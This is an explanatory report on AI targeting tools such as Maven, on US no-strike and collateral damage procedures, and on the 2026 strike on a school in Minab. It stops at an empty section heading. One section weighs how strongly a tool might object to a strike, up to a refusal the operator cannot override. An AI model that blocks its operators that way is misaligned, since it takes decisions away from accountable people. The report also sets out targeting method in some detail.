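# Should AI Targeting Tools Flag or Contest Possible Protected Sites?

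## What do AI targeting tools do, and what would it mean for one to object?

An AI decision support system is software that uses AI to help people plan or decide, but leaves the final decision to a person. Armed forces use such systems for supply, maintenance, forecasting and targeting. In targeting, the software helps staff find possible targets, rank them, match weapons to them and estimate the harm an attack would do. The best-known example is the Maven Smart System, the US military's main AI-assisted targeting platform, which the data company Palantir builds. According to press reports, Israel has used similar tools in Gaza, and both sides have used them in the war in Ukraine.

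Some of the places these systems process are schools, hospitals and other protected sites. Armed forces may not attack a protected site unless it has become a military objective. A military objective is an object that contributes effectively to military action and whose destruction, capture or neutralisation offers a definite military advantage at the time. A school can become one if troops store shells there, and it can regain its protection when they leave. Hospitals and cultural property have extra protection. Before attacking a hospital that the enemy is misusing, for example, an attacker must normally give a warning and allow time for the misuse to stop. A building's status therefore depends on its current use, but the people who plan a strike often work from records of how it was used some years ago.

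### One building, six phases

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) sets out the six-phase cycle that US forces use to plan attacks. The phases can overlap, and staff often go back a step. According to the legal scholar Jessica Dorsey's *Proportionality under Pressure* (2025), AI is used mostly in target development, capabilities analysis and mission execution. As a hypothetical example, a long, low building stands at the edge of an army depot. An intelligence record from ten years ago describes it as an ammunition store, but the army has since given it up and a charity now runs a clinic there.

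In phase 1 the commander sets objectives, such as cutting the enemy's ammunition supply, and issues guidance. Nobody has mentioned the block yet, but the guidance already determines what kinds of target the staff will look for and who may approve them.

In phase 2, target development, the block becomes a candidate target. Analysts study the enemy's ammunition supply as a system, pick out the depot and open an electronic folder on each building in it. Software can help by marking trucks in satellite images or pulling up the old record. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that Maven's users can also generate lists of targets by type and order them by strategic importance. This phase includes two human checks, vetting and validation. In vetting, intelligence analysts check that the information supporting a target is accurate. This step is optional, and the doctrine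 reserves it for targets that the commander thinks staff may have misidentified or that may have both military and civilian uses. Validation then tests the target against the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement. If the clinic is on the no-strike list, a military database of places that forces may not attack unless someone formally changes their status, it should be removed at this point. If it is not on the list and nobody questions the old record, the block goes forward as an ammunition store.

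In phase 3 the staff choose a weapon and carry out collateral damage estimation, the step-by-step procedure for predicting harm to civilians and civilian objects near a target. AI can speed up both jobs. But the estimate starts from the target's description. If a hospital is listed as an "ammunition store", the staff will count the houses across the road but may leave out the patients inside.

In phase 4, the commander approves, rejects or amends the prioritised target list, normally based on a briefing that summarises long target folders. Orders then go out to the units. Maven can suggest which unit is best placed to strike and draft a course of action for it, including the direction of attack and the munitions. As a result, much of the strike package may exist before a pilot or missile crew hears of the block.

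Phase 5 is the mission itself. The unit plans in detail, and staff are supposed to confirm that the target still serves the objective and that its location is accurate. This is the last point when someone could notice the clinic. Targets that turn up during the day's operations go through a compressed version of the process, and the doctrine accepts that staff may know less about them. In phase 6, analysts assess the results. Klare reports that Maven can review damage reports and produce new target lists within minutes, so a building still standing after a strike could soon be back in phase 2.

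### The Maven Smart System

Project Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon effort to apply AI to drone footage that analysts had no time to watch. Google worked on it at first but withdrew in 2018 after employees protested, and Palantir took over as the main contractor. The fullest public description of the current platform is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Maven puts many streams of data on one map. In 2024, it drew on 179 sources at US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East. Image-recognition models search satellite images and drone video and put a yellow box around each possible target. In the same program, a user can select a box, compare the available aircraft or missiles by distance, fuel and time to strike, order the attack, and watch the result.

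Language models, programs that read and write text, came later. They let users ask the system questions in plain English, work through documents and look for patterns across thousands of detections. Anthropic's model Claude did this work during the 2026 war with Iran. The Pentagon has since told its suppliers to remove Claude, after Anthropic refused to lift its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons.

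Maven has plainly increased the number of targets US forces can strike. CSIS reports that it helped them strike more than 1,000 in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, ten times what had been possible before. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a cell of about 20 people using Maven matched the output of a cell of more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. CSIS also holds that this speed does not reduce analytical rigour, but the evidence for that is much thinner. In *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, Shabibi (2026) found no evidence that the early use of military AI in Somalia reduced civilian harm. Those were first experiments with a much simpler system, so they do not settle how the current one performs.

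Pentagon policy still requires people to select every target (Defense One, 2026). The Yeshiva World's *Targeting Overhaul*, which relays reporting by Bloomberg, describes dozens of changes to Maven since a US strike hit a school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026. These changes allow the platform to flag inconsistencies in the underlying intelligence and help analysts judge whether a building is in military or civilian use. Maven cannot remove a target by itself or correct the official databases.

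### Decision support is not an autonomous weapon

Once someone activates it, an autonomous weapon identifies, selects and attacks targets without further human action. It need not use AI, and some people count landmines as autonomous weapons. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, by Blanchard and Bruun (2025) of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, distinguishes these weapons from decision support systems by where each operates in the targeting cycle and how it does harm. Autonomous weapons operate only during a mission, and a false identification can kill at once. Decision support systems operate in several phases of the cycle, and their errors do harm only if people act on them.

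An objection from a decision support tool is worth discussing because a person can receive it between the tool's output and the attack. That gap can be narrow. In *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting*, Rozouvan reports for the defence publisher Janes on conversations with Palantir staff about how far customers can automate the software behind Maven. By that account, the human role can shrink to approving a target, after which the system links the sensor to the weapon. Dorsey warns that people treat errors in decision support as harmless because they presume a human will catch them.

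### Four degrees of objection

Software can object by producing an output that counts against the target, such as a line of text, a question or a disabled button. It doesn't need a view about the strike to do this. Suppose that during phase 2 the system matches the block to a health ministry list that shows a clinic at that address.

The mildest response is to **flag**, which means warning that the site may be protected without changing the target's progress. The words "possible medical site" appear in the target folder. The analyst can investigate the warning, dismiss it or never open it, and the target still moves on towards validation without anyone having to overrule the warning. The log records the warning, its time and, if the designers included this, whether anyone opened it.

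A tool **contests** a target when it displays reasons against it and prompts for a recorded answer. The screen now shows that the ministry list dates from last year, that the ammunition record is ten years old, and that recent images show a new gate onto the public street. It also prompts for evidence of military use today. The analyst or the officer in charge of validation can overrule the tool by answering, and the answer stays in the folder under that person's name. The target can still go forward if nobody answers, but the commander in phase 4, and any later inquiry, can see that nobody did.

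A **hold** stops the block from moving forward until a named person releases it, and the log records who did so, when and on what grounds. Its effect depends almost entirely on who that person is. If the analyst who nominated the block can also release it, a hold adds only one more click to a contest. If only a military lawyer or a senior commander can, the software in effect sends the decision up the chain of command. Adding holds looks like a modest engineering step. The brochure for Palantir's *Target Workbench* (2023), a targeting application, shows targets passing through stages such as "In Investigation" and "Sent for Approval", with access that depends on the user's role. Human procedures already include something similar. When a headquarters has placed restrictions on a target, nobody may exceed them until that headquarters agrees.

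To **refuse** is to decline the task in a way that the operator cannot override. The system will not prepare a strike package for the block, and the log records the request and the refusal. The commander keeps the authority to attack, and the staff could plan the strike by hand or with other software. Overruling the refusal means changing the software or its settings, which only whoever controls the configuration can do. That is perhaps a higher headquarters or the vendor, and the people there may know nothing about this particular block.

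### Three kinds of tool

How good an objection is depends on the technology that produces it, and "AI" is too vague a term to identify that technology. Writing about military systems in general, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Saying "AI"* that a criticism that is fair to one type often does not hold for another.

The simplest tool is a database lookup, which doesn't require AI. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* describes Palantir's Collateral Concern Check, which searches a circle around a proposed target for sites such as schools, hospitals and housing. The customer chooses the size of the circle, the number of checks and the data to search, but the global no-strike list is always included. If someone has recorded a clinic in that data, the lookup will find it and can display the entry. Otherwise the result is a miss, meaning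 the tool gives no warning about a protected site.

An image recogniser, which is a model trained on labelled pictures, can flag a possible protected site even if nobody has listed it. It might pick out ambulances, a red cross on the roof or a new wall between the building and a depot. Palantir's targeting software already offers AI detections of civilians, which users confirm or reject before adding them to the collateral check. But a building's purpose is often invisible from above, since a clinic and a store can have the same roof.

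A language model could work from the written record. Arnav Jagasia, a Palantir engineer whom the magazine interviewed, points out that much information about civilian life is in news stories, aid workers' reports and social media posts, far more than staff could read at the pace of targeting. A model could find the charity's annual report, connect it to the address and explain why the old record looks wrong. It is the only one of the three that could fully contest a target, by giving reasons specific to the case and answering follow-up questions. But it can also write a fluent reason that has no basis, and an analyst in a hurry may not be able to tell.

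The type of tool does not determine how strongly it objects. A simple lookup can trigger a hold if its designers write that rule, and a sophisticated language model may only add a flag.

### Why the question is open

Each step from flag to refuse makes it harder for a strike on the clinic to go ahead unnoticed, but also makes it harder to strike a real ammunition store. David Deptula, a retired US general who ran air operations over Afghanistan, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that restrictive approval rules once made US forces miss a chance to kill the Taliban leader Mullah Omar, and that planners in 2015 could wait more than 45 days for approval of a target in Syria. He welcomes tools that check for civilians, but doubts they have a place in a war with China, where he expects thousands of targets a day. A Pentagon official who spoke to the magazine anonymously drew nearly the opposite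 conclusion about such a war, arguing that forces that rely on speed put civilians at much higher risk, so even small protections are worth having.

Giving a tool the power to hold a target also raises a problem of authority. Under the Joint Chiefs of Staff's doctrine, the intelligence agencies can tell a commander during vetting that a target looks doubtful, but the commander can still attack it. The tool would therefore have more power to stop an attack than the agencies do, at least until someone released the target.

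The tool will also sometimes raise a false alarm, warning about a site that is in fact a lawful target. This does little harm if the tool only flags the site, but may do a great deal if it refuses to proceed. Even flags take up attention. The doctrine advises against vetting every target largely because doing so would strain the intelligence agencies and draw effort away from the targets most likely to be mistakes. If a tool warned about every building near a depot, its users could miss the one warning about the clinic.

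## How do armed forces already check for protected sites?

People already check for protected sites using the no-strike list, vetting and validation, and collateral damage estimation. A warning from a targeting tool would add to these checks. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), an instruction that applies to every US command, sets out most of the procedure. A 2009 Joint Chiefs text with the same title is also public.

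The rules have changed since then. Defense Daily, a trade newspaper, reports that a later, classified version dropped the casualty cut-off value, a central feature, in 2018. Another version followed in May 2021. No replacement is publicly known, so the 2021 version is probably in force, but its text does not appear to be public and some details below may be out of date. A separate 2023 instruction governs how commands assess reports of civilian casualties after a strike, and the Department of War's *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations* (2026) still treats it as current.

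### The no-strike list

Each US regional command keeps a no-strike list for the countries where it may have to fight. The regional commander approves the list and should appoint one coordinator to run it. The entries are in a central intelligence database that also holds records of military targets, and every facility in it has a code for its function. For example, 43410 means a hospital, 43420 a clinic and 49610 an ordinary school. Staff make a first draft of the list by searching the database for the protected codes, so this search misses a school with a military code.

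The instruction sorts protected facilities into two categories. Category I covers the more sensitive ones: hospitals and clinics, schools, places of worship, historical sites, embassies, the premises of aid organisations, refugee camps, prisons, dams, and plants that could release toxic chemicals. It also covers facilities that keep astronauts safe. Category II covers many other civilian facilities, including housing, markets, stadiums, power and water supply, banks, police stations and food stores.

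The list does not match the law exactly. Governments can add sites for political reasons, and Germany attached a reservation to NATO's *AJP-3.9* (2016), the alliance's targeting doctrine, to make clear that an attack on a listed site does not always break the law. Omissions from the list are more dangerous, because an unlisted school has the same legal protection as a listed one.

Intelligence agencies, military units, other government departments and allies can propose entries. An analyst at the command verifies the proposal, which then goes to the intelligence organisation responsible for that type of facility for approval. The Defense Intelligence Agency supervises this work and looks for duplicate records and wrong coordinates or function codes. If a site is in danger, the command can list it first and verify it later.

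Coverage is uneven, though. If there is a target list, analysts use it to decide where to look for protected sites. Without a target list or a defined search area, they work through towns by size, starting with the national capital and leaving places of fewer than 20,000 people until last. The Joint Chiefs of Staff also warned in 2009 that commands could not expect the same level of detail for countries outside the intelligence agencies' priorities.

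Aid organisations generally cannot enter their own locations in the database. They tell the military where they work, often through a government department or the United Nations, which aid workers call humanitarian deconfliction. The 2015 instruction tells commands to expect this information by fax, phone, email or personal visit, and the coordinator must then make sure someone enters it in the database. A good report includes precise coordinates, an outline of the site, the number of staff and their working hours. According to the instruction, the information may be incomplete or hard to verify without regular contact. The command must also pass every update down to its units, which must check each target against the latest list before they attack. A clinic can therefore be missing from a unit's list even if the charity that runs it reported it correctly.

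### How a site loses its protection

If enemy troops start to use a listed school, analysts add a second record with a military code alongside the school's own. The command takes the school off the no-strike list, places it on a target list, and records the time and the reason. Only the regional commander or a designated representative may make this change, unless a higher authority decides otherwise. In effect, the procedure already holds an attack until the change is made. Forces may attack without the paperwork only if intelligence confirms military use and time is short, or if troops are taking fire from the site.

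If there is no sign after 12 months that the school is returning to civilian use, the command should have the civilian record removed, leaving only the military one. The intelligence centre should then keep the site under review, but the instruction only recommends periodic checks and sets no interval. The instruction has no equally detailed procedure for a site that changes from military to civilian use. A barracks that becomes a clinic is added to the no-strike list only if somebody notices the change and nominates it.

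Commands also keep a restricted target list, which is easy to confuse with the no-strike list. A restricted target is a valid military target that forces may attack only within certain limits. An enemy headquarters might be on the list because intelligence officers are listening to its calls, or a fuel depot because a large bomb would pollute a river. Each entry gives the reason, the limits and the person who can approve an attack. Staff must keep the two lists separate and compare them whenever either changes. A clinic does not belong on the restricted list, because listing it there would mean it was a lawful target.

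### Vetting and validation

Target development includes two human checks: vetting, which covers the facts about a target, and validation, which covers the rules for attacking it. Those rules include the rules of engagement, the orders on when forces may shoot. Under the 2009 instruction, intelligence centres contribute to vetting by establishing or confirming what a place under consideration is used for.

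A target can pass validation on a false description. An officer who validates an attack on an enemy ammunition store has made no legal error if the building is what the record says it is. Vetting checks whether the record is right, but it is optional and meant for doubtful or mixed-use targets, so an old record that looks complete may give nobody a reason to request it. Vetting can also be rushed. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *CJCSI 3370.01B* (2016), which sets standards for target development, defines a timeframe for "expedited" vetting. Validation, by contrast, applies to every candidate target, and the damage estimate must stop if nobody can confirm that the target has been validated.

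### Estimating the harm around a target

Collateral damage estimation, as the Joint Chiefs of Staff describe it, comes down to five questions:

1. Has someone positively identified the target?
2. Are there civilians, protected sites or hazards such as toxic chemicals within range of the weapon's effects?
3. Could a different weapon or method of attack reduce the harm and still achieve the mission?
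4. If not, how many civilian casualties is the attack likely to cause?
5. Would the harm be excessive in relation to the expected military advantage, and does a higher commander have to decide?

To answer the second question, an analyst looks up the collateral effects radius and draws a circle of that size around the target. For the first three levels of the estimate, the tables set this radius so that a person standing unprotected in the open beyond it has less than a 10 per cent chance of a serious wound. The radius includes an allowance for the weapon's inaccuracy. If the analyst finds nothing protected inside the circle, the estimate is "low" and the analyst can stop. Otherwise it is "high" and the analyst goes on to the next level, where a narrower choice of weapons usually gives a smaller radius.

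In this example, an army depot has an ammunition store in use, and there is a clinic 120 metres away. All the figures are invented because the real tables are on a classified network.

| Level | What the analyst assumes | Invented radius | Result for a clinic at 120 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Almost any conventional weapon | 1,000 m | High |
| 2 | A precision-guided weapon, warhead not yet chosen | 400 m | High |
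| 3 | One particular warhead and fuze | 150 m | High |
| 4 | The same warhead, exploding inside the target | 60 m | Low |
| 5 | A count of likely casualties | – | Not needed |

The analyst first checks the no-strike list. The store is not on it, but the clinic is, with the correct code and position. The analyst also examines a recent image for protected sites that are missing from the list, and may not ignore a habitable building just because it is small. The image should be no more than 90 days old, but the force commander can extend this limit to 180 days if nothing suggests that the area has changed.

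At level 3, the staff choose a bomb with a delayed fuze so that it explodes inside the store, but debris could still reach the clinic. At level 4, the analyst instead assumes that nearby civilians are indoors and asks whether the blast would damage their building. At 120 metres it should not, so the estimate is low. The commander can approve the strike, but only with that warhead and fuze or a warhead with a smaller radius. A waiting tent at the same distance would have changed the result. Canvas does not stop fragments, so tents count as outdoor sites, and an outdoor site inside the level 3 radius requires a casualty estimate.

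Now move the clinic to 50 metres from the aim point, so that half of it lies inside the 60-metre radius. Level 4 comes out high. The staff can try aiming at the far end of the store, as long as the bomb would still destroy it. They can also take account of walls or buildings that would shield the clinic. If none of this is enough, they go to level 5 and calculate:

casualty estimate = (affected floor area in square feet ÷ 1,000) × people per 1,000 square feet × casualty factor

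The clinic has 3,000 square feet of floor space, of which 1,500 are affected. A population density table lists ten people per 1,000 square feet by day and one by night. The casualty factor is 0.25 because the clinic touches only the outer half of the radius, but it would be 1 if any part of the clinic were in the inner half. The estimate is 3.75 casualties by day and 0.375 by night, which the analyst rounds up to four and one.

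### Who approves, and what became of the cut-off value

Under the 2015 rules, the analyst then compared these figures with the non-combatant casualty cut-off value, the number of expected civilian casualties above which a commander had to ask for higher approval. With a cut-off of two, the strike could go ahead only at night. With a cut-off of zero, the strike was "5 High", and the decision went to the Secretary of Defense or the President unless standing orders had delegated it. A target could go to that level even with a low estimate if, for instance, an attack might cause a flood, release toxic chemicals or have effects across a border. A target with both a military and a civilian function always needed a level 5 estimate, and the analyst had to count everyone inside as a civilian unless intelligence showed otherwise.

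Peter Gersten, a retired Air Force officer who headed the Predator drone cell when the war in Afghanistan began, told Defense Daily that the cut-off grew out of the failure to kill Mullah Omar in October 2001. A military lawyer had stopped the shot because nobody could prove that the four people around Omar were bodyguards. Commanders wanted a limit they could set in advance. It was 30 for the invasion of Iraq in 2003, and zero for most targets during much of the Obama administration. The limit was not always much of an obstacle. Gersten said that when he woke General Lloyd Austin, then head of Central Command, to ask for a limit of 15, Austin left the decision to him every time.

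The Pentagon told the newspaper that it had dropped the cut-off values because they were neither effective nor useful. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch thought they had at least forced a discussion of how much civilian harm was acceptable. Chris Woods, then director of Airwars, said there was strong evidence that civilians fared better when the cut-off was lower. But Marc Garlasco, a former Pentagon targeting officer who advises the Dutch organisation PAX, thought the cut-off had served little purpose, because nobody compared the predicted deaths with the actual ones. He said his team had used old census figures for Iraq in 2003.

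Garlasco's complaint is about the estimate itself, so abolishing the cut-off does not resolve it. Larry Lewis, who wrote a study of civilian casualties for the Joint Staff, also told the newspaper that predicted damage differs from actual damage and that the Pentagon should measure the gap. There is little recent evidence that it can. The Department of War accepts that three US strikes in Yemen in April 2025 killed 153 civilians, but the units involved made no site visits and interviewed no witnesses, because the area was contested.

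Any current threshold for sending an estimate to a higher commander is not public. One probably still exists, because the 2015 text already allowed rules of engagement and orders from higher headquarters to set other thresholds.

### What the estimate leaves out

Even a careful estimate assumes that the weapon works as designed and omits people whose presence nobody can predict, such as drivers on a nearby road. No estimate is required for tank guns or for most guns and unguided rockets fired from aircraft. When time is short, aircrew or troops on the ground can make a rougher estimate, often by voice, in what the instruction calls a "degraded mode".

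It also leaves out secondary explosions, which matter a good deal for an ammunition store. The 60-metre radius in the example covers the bomb but not the shells it might set off. In March 2017, a US aircraft dropped a single bomb on two snipers in a building in Mosul, Iraq. According to the Pentagon, the bomb also set off explosives that Islamic State had planted there, and more than 100 civilians died. The officer who approved the strike did not know that civilians were in the building.

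The Joint Chiefs of Staff treat the damage estimate as advice to the commander and say it should not be the "sole justification to impede or delay fires on a legal military target". The French joint centre for doctrine (CICDE, 2014) similarly calls its method a decision-support tool rather than a restrictive framework. A targeting tool that held a strike only because the predicted damage was high would be hard to reconcile with these texts. A tool that flagged doubt about whether the target was military at all would conflict with them much less, because the American sentence covers only fires on legal military targets.

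### When the target is the clinic

The damage estimate covers harm around a target that someone other than the analyst has already identified. The analyst only confirms that somebody has made a positive identification, and must stop if nobody has. The 2015 revision reworded the first of the five questions to make this division of work clearer.

The long, low building from the previous section now houses the clinic, but an old record describes it as an ammunition store. The charity has not reported the clinic, so the list check finds only a military code. Nobody asks for vetting because the record looks sound, and the building passes validation because an ammunition store is a proper target. The analyst then draws a radius outwards from the walls and looks for civilians in the surrounding area, so the estimate leaves out the patients inside. If the building stands far enough from everything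 else, the result is "1 Low", the method's lowest risk level, and staff may use almost any conventional weapon in the US inventory.

An analyst could still catch the mistake. At level 1 the analyst must ask whether the target also has a civilian use, and the recent image of the surroundings will normally show the target too. If patients are queuing at the door, the process ought to stop. The same rules help when a protected building stands on a military base, because staff must record it separately and assume that its function is protected unless they confirm otherwise. These safeguards depend on an analyst looking critically at a building that colleagues have already labelled. According to a footnote, the 90-day rule for images sets no standard for refreshing the database, so a photograph from last week can appear beside a label from ten years ago.

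The Joint Chiefs of Staff knew about this problem and report in another footnote, attached to the question about identification, that most collateral damage incidents result from misidentified targets. They give no figures, and the pattern may partly reflect how well the estimate protects neighbouring buildings. Even so, it means that the most elaborate existing check addresses the less common cause. Findings reported in Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) point to outdated targeting data in the case of the school in Minab. Just Security observes that an officer who sincerely believed the school was an empty military facility could have predicted minimal harm to civilians. Software that only runs the list check faster would search the same records, so a tool needs evidence from another source to warn that the target itself is a clinic.

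## Why did no warning stop the strike on the school in Minab?

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, at least one US missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran, during an attack on a neighbouring Revolutionary Guard naval base. Teachers had heard that bombs were falling on Tehran and were phoning parents to fetch their children when the missile struck. Evidence that the building was a school did exist in other sources. An American analyst had recognised it as one about seven years earlier, and satellite images showed its playground.

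The best-sourced death toll comes from Airwars, which spent months checking names against public sources. Airwars identified 157 of the dead, according to the Associated Press's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026): 123 children, none older than 13, and 34 adults, including 26 school staff and five parents. It puts the full toll between 157 and 168. A UN mission also reported 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

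Iranian figures are higher and inconsistent. State media soon reported a total of 168 dead. *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (Cohen, CNN, July) cites state media for 168 children and 14 adults, while The New York Times (2026) cites Iranian officials for at least 175 dead. Some of the difference may come from confusion over whether the 168 included adults. Independent researchers could not visit the site to check, and the explosions left many bodies unrecognisable.

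### The unpublished inquiry

A preliminary assessment in March found the United States at fault, according to an unnamed official in an NPR story carried by the radio station WYSU (2026). A general from outside Central Command then led a formal investigation. Members of Congress say the general submitted a first version in April. In May, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said the investigation was "coming to an end" (Bloomberg Government, *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says*, 2026).

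In October, Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) reported, citing Bloomberg, that advisers to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had told staff to withhold the report until after the 3 November elections at the earliest. Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported the same. EconoTimes still described the inquiry as unpublished on 23 October. President Trump said in June that he did not think the United States had carried out the attack, but in July he said that old intelligence or a mistake by US forces was possible.

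As a result, most of what is known about the causes comes from anonymous officials, some of whom may have wanted to protect their own agency. Another source of evidence may also be missing. The Defense Intelligence Agency normally reviews all the relevant imagery and intelligence after a notable strike, but three sources told Cohen that nobody had ordered this review by early July. A US official replied that the formal investigation was meant to replace it, and that the failures went back years.

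### How the building changed

The school building once belonged to the base. The New York Times compared satellite images and found that a fence was built between them sometime from 2013 to 2016. The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* dates the wall to 2015 and the separate entrances to sometime between mid-2015 and early 2016. The images also show that the watchtowers near the building were removed, three public entrances opened, a sports field was painted on the asphalt, and the walls were painted blue and pink. The play area is visible on Google Earth from 2017. These are the firmest facts in the case because anyone with the images can check them.

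Some of these signs are ambiguous. Soldiers also play football, and the Associated Press places the school inside the same outer wall as a Guard base. Some of the pupils were children of officers who worked there. Those children were still civilians, and a tool that judged a building mainly by its neighbours would have misjudged the school. Public gates and brightly painted walls are harder to explain on a naval base, especially when compared with an older picture that shows neither.

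To flag the school, a tool needed an image from the time of the old record, a recent image, and a standing instruction to compare the two for every building on the target list. The military had software that could do this. According to former military leaders cited in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), reviewers usually look at a planned target again 24 to 48 hours before the strike and can send it for a computer comparison of satellite images if something seems odd. It is unclear whether anyone did so at Minab. The review process was weak because reviewers with an old label and only a current picture had little reason to doubt the label, and therefore little reason to request the comparison that would have shown it was wrong.

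Written sources could also have provided a warning. According to Albergotti, Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings, and a simple internet search might have prevented the disaster. A tool would have had to search by place, probably in Persian, and show the result to whoever was reviewing the target.

### The analyst's note

In 2019 an American intelligence analyst noticed that the naval building had changed. The analyst recorded this in a digital tool not linked to the official target database, as The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* explains in a summary of a Los Angeles Times report. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated the database. A US official similarly told the Associated Press that one analyst had identified the school up to seven years ago, but that word did not spread far enough between agencies and the people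 who developed targets did not know the building was a school.

*Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), an article in a partisan newsletter, says that Bloomberg also reported the note. This is probably not independent confirmation. According to The Decoder, the Defense Intelligence Agency was responding to Bloomberg, which suggests that the Los Angeles Times had republished a Bloomberg story. But the Associated Press had its own source, and the accounts agree on the main point.

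This was perhaps the easiest chance to take, because the analyst had already done the difficult part by, in effect, flagging the school. But the flag was in a place where no target developer would see it. If the two systems had been connected, a basic lookup without AI could have matched the note to the target by its coordinates. Someone with the authority to change the building's code would then have had to read the result. The several reviews that changed nothing suggest that this would not have been easy to ensure. It is not publicly known whether the analyst also proposed the school for the no-strike list.

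The Decoder also cites a New York Times report that the imagery used for the strike was seven years old. If that is right, its age cannot fully explain the lack of a warning. Images from 2019 would already have shown the sports field and painted walls, so a person or program checking them for signs of a school could have found some.

### The ageing database

The Defense Intelligence Agency keeps the central database of possible targets, known as MIDB, where every location has a reference number and an agency responsible for updating its entry. MIDB dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual updates. Its automated successor, MARS, is years behind schedule, and the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020. In Syria in the mid-2010s, some target data was 10 or 20 years old. At least two other intelligence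 databases have never been connected to the central one, according to the Los Angeles Times report that The Decoder summarises.

Analysts were probably not regularly correcting the database's entries for Minab. The New York Times notes that the agency had long given Iran's navy less attention than Iran's missiles, China or North Korea. Somebody familiar with the process told the Washington Post that either the agency or Central Command's own intelligence staff was probably responsible for updating this entry, and that the volume of targets could have overwhelmed the analysts there. A program that flagged stale entries would have to send each warning to whichever of the two offices was responsible, and that office would need people free to investigate it.

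MARS might have helped, but only if it also drew on data from the tool where the analyst had left the note. A faster database with the same entries would have produced the same target. The problem also doesn't depend on any one piece of software. In 1999, US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people. The CIA, working from outdated maps, had mistaken the building for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. George Tenet, then the CIA's director, told Congress that database maintenance had suffered because his workforce was "spread thin".

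### The label on the target

People briefed on the preliminary findings told The New York Times that the Defense Intelligence Agency's "target coding" had already marked the school building as a military target when officers at Central Command created the strike coordinates from the agency's outdated data. *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence* cites two sources who gave a similar account of the outdated data. In March, investigators did not yet know how the old data had reached Central Command, or whether the agency had newer data.

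Sources disagree about how the building was labeled. One person told the Washington Post that it was on the target list as a factory. Another mentioned an arms depot in the area but did not know whether the missile hit the wrong building or the intelligence was wrong. The Los Angeles Times report describes a naval facility. Any of the three would pass validation because each is a plausible military objective.

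How the database listed the building affects what a warning would have required. If the building had its own entry as a factory, somebody could have corrected that entry, and later searches would have found a school. But if it appeared only as part of a naval base, there may have been no separate entry to correct. A tool would first have had to detect that the block behind the new wall was no longer part of the base. US procedure requires staff to record a protected building on a military base separately, but they can do this only after someone notices the building.

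The no-strike list was unlikely to catch the error either, because its first draft comes from a database search that misses a school listed under a military code. An outside organisation could have reported the school, but it seems very unlikely that anyone would give the Pentagon the coordinates of a school for Revolutionary Guard families.

### Alerts about old intelligence

Some warnings reached people who could have stopped the strike. Cohen reports, citing CNN's anonymous sources, that senior commanders bypassed alerts in critical databases warning that the intelligence on possible targets in Iran was severely out of date, and approved strikes including the one on the school. Two of the sources said the commanders did this for "expediency", because they were in a hurry to supply targets for the start of the war. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school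 strike, report reveals* (2026), which relays CNN's account, adds that the alerts were built into the platform where staff develop targets, and that analysts could not update everything in time.

If this account is accurate, the alerts were flags and, unlike in 2019, they reached the right readers. But they were too general. An alert about a record's age means that the entry might be wrong, and it looks the same whether the site is a real missile depot or a building that is now a school. When a large share of the list is out of date, a commander can't tell from such alerts which targets need attention first.

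A more useful warning would have combined the age of the entry with something specific to the building, such as the new gates or the analyst's note. Analysts with little time could then have started with the doubtful sites. People who had decided to accept old intelligence for the sake of speed might still have dismissed such a warning, although "this may be a school" is harder to dismiss than "this record is old". The public record does not show how many alerts there were or what the one on this target looked like.

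### Was the target vetted?

Vetting, which is optional, was the human step most likely to catch the error. Central Command reviewed its targets before the campaign, but it is unclear whether anyone requested vetting for this target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting on the first day of a new campaign. Three people who know the process told the Washington Post that, given the speed and scale of the operation, older targets may not have been vetted again. Neither account is direct evidence about this building.

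When the Defense Intelligence Agency's data is old, intelligence officers are supposed to update it with imagery or data from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which supplies and studies satellite images. An interviewee told The Intercept (2026) that staff should corroborate the intelligence and then examine the target, and the civilians around it, as close to real time as possible. The US officials who spoke to The New York Times could not explain why nobody had double-checked the old information in this case. They said verification sometimes lapses in the opening days of a war.

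If nobody vetted the target, a tool could have helped by flagging it for vetting once the supporting intelligence passed a certain age. If someone did vet it, the analysts probably worked from the same database entry, and they needed a recent image or the 2019 note alongside it. Only the inquiry can establish which happened. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, and that as early as 2017 he could barely find people for the work.

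### The cuts to civilian-harm staff

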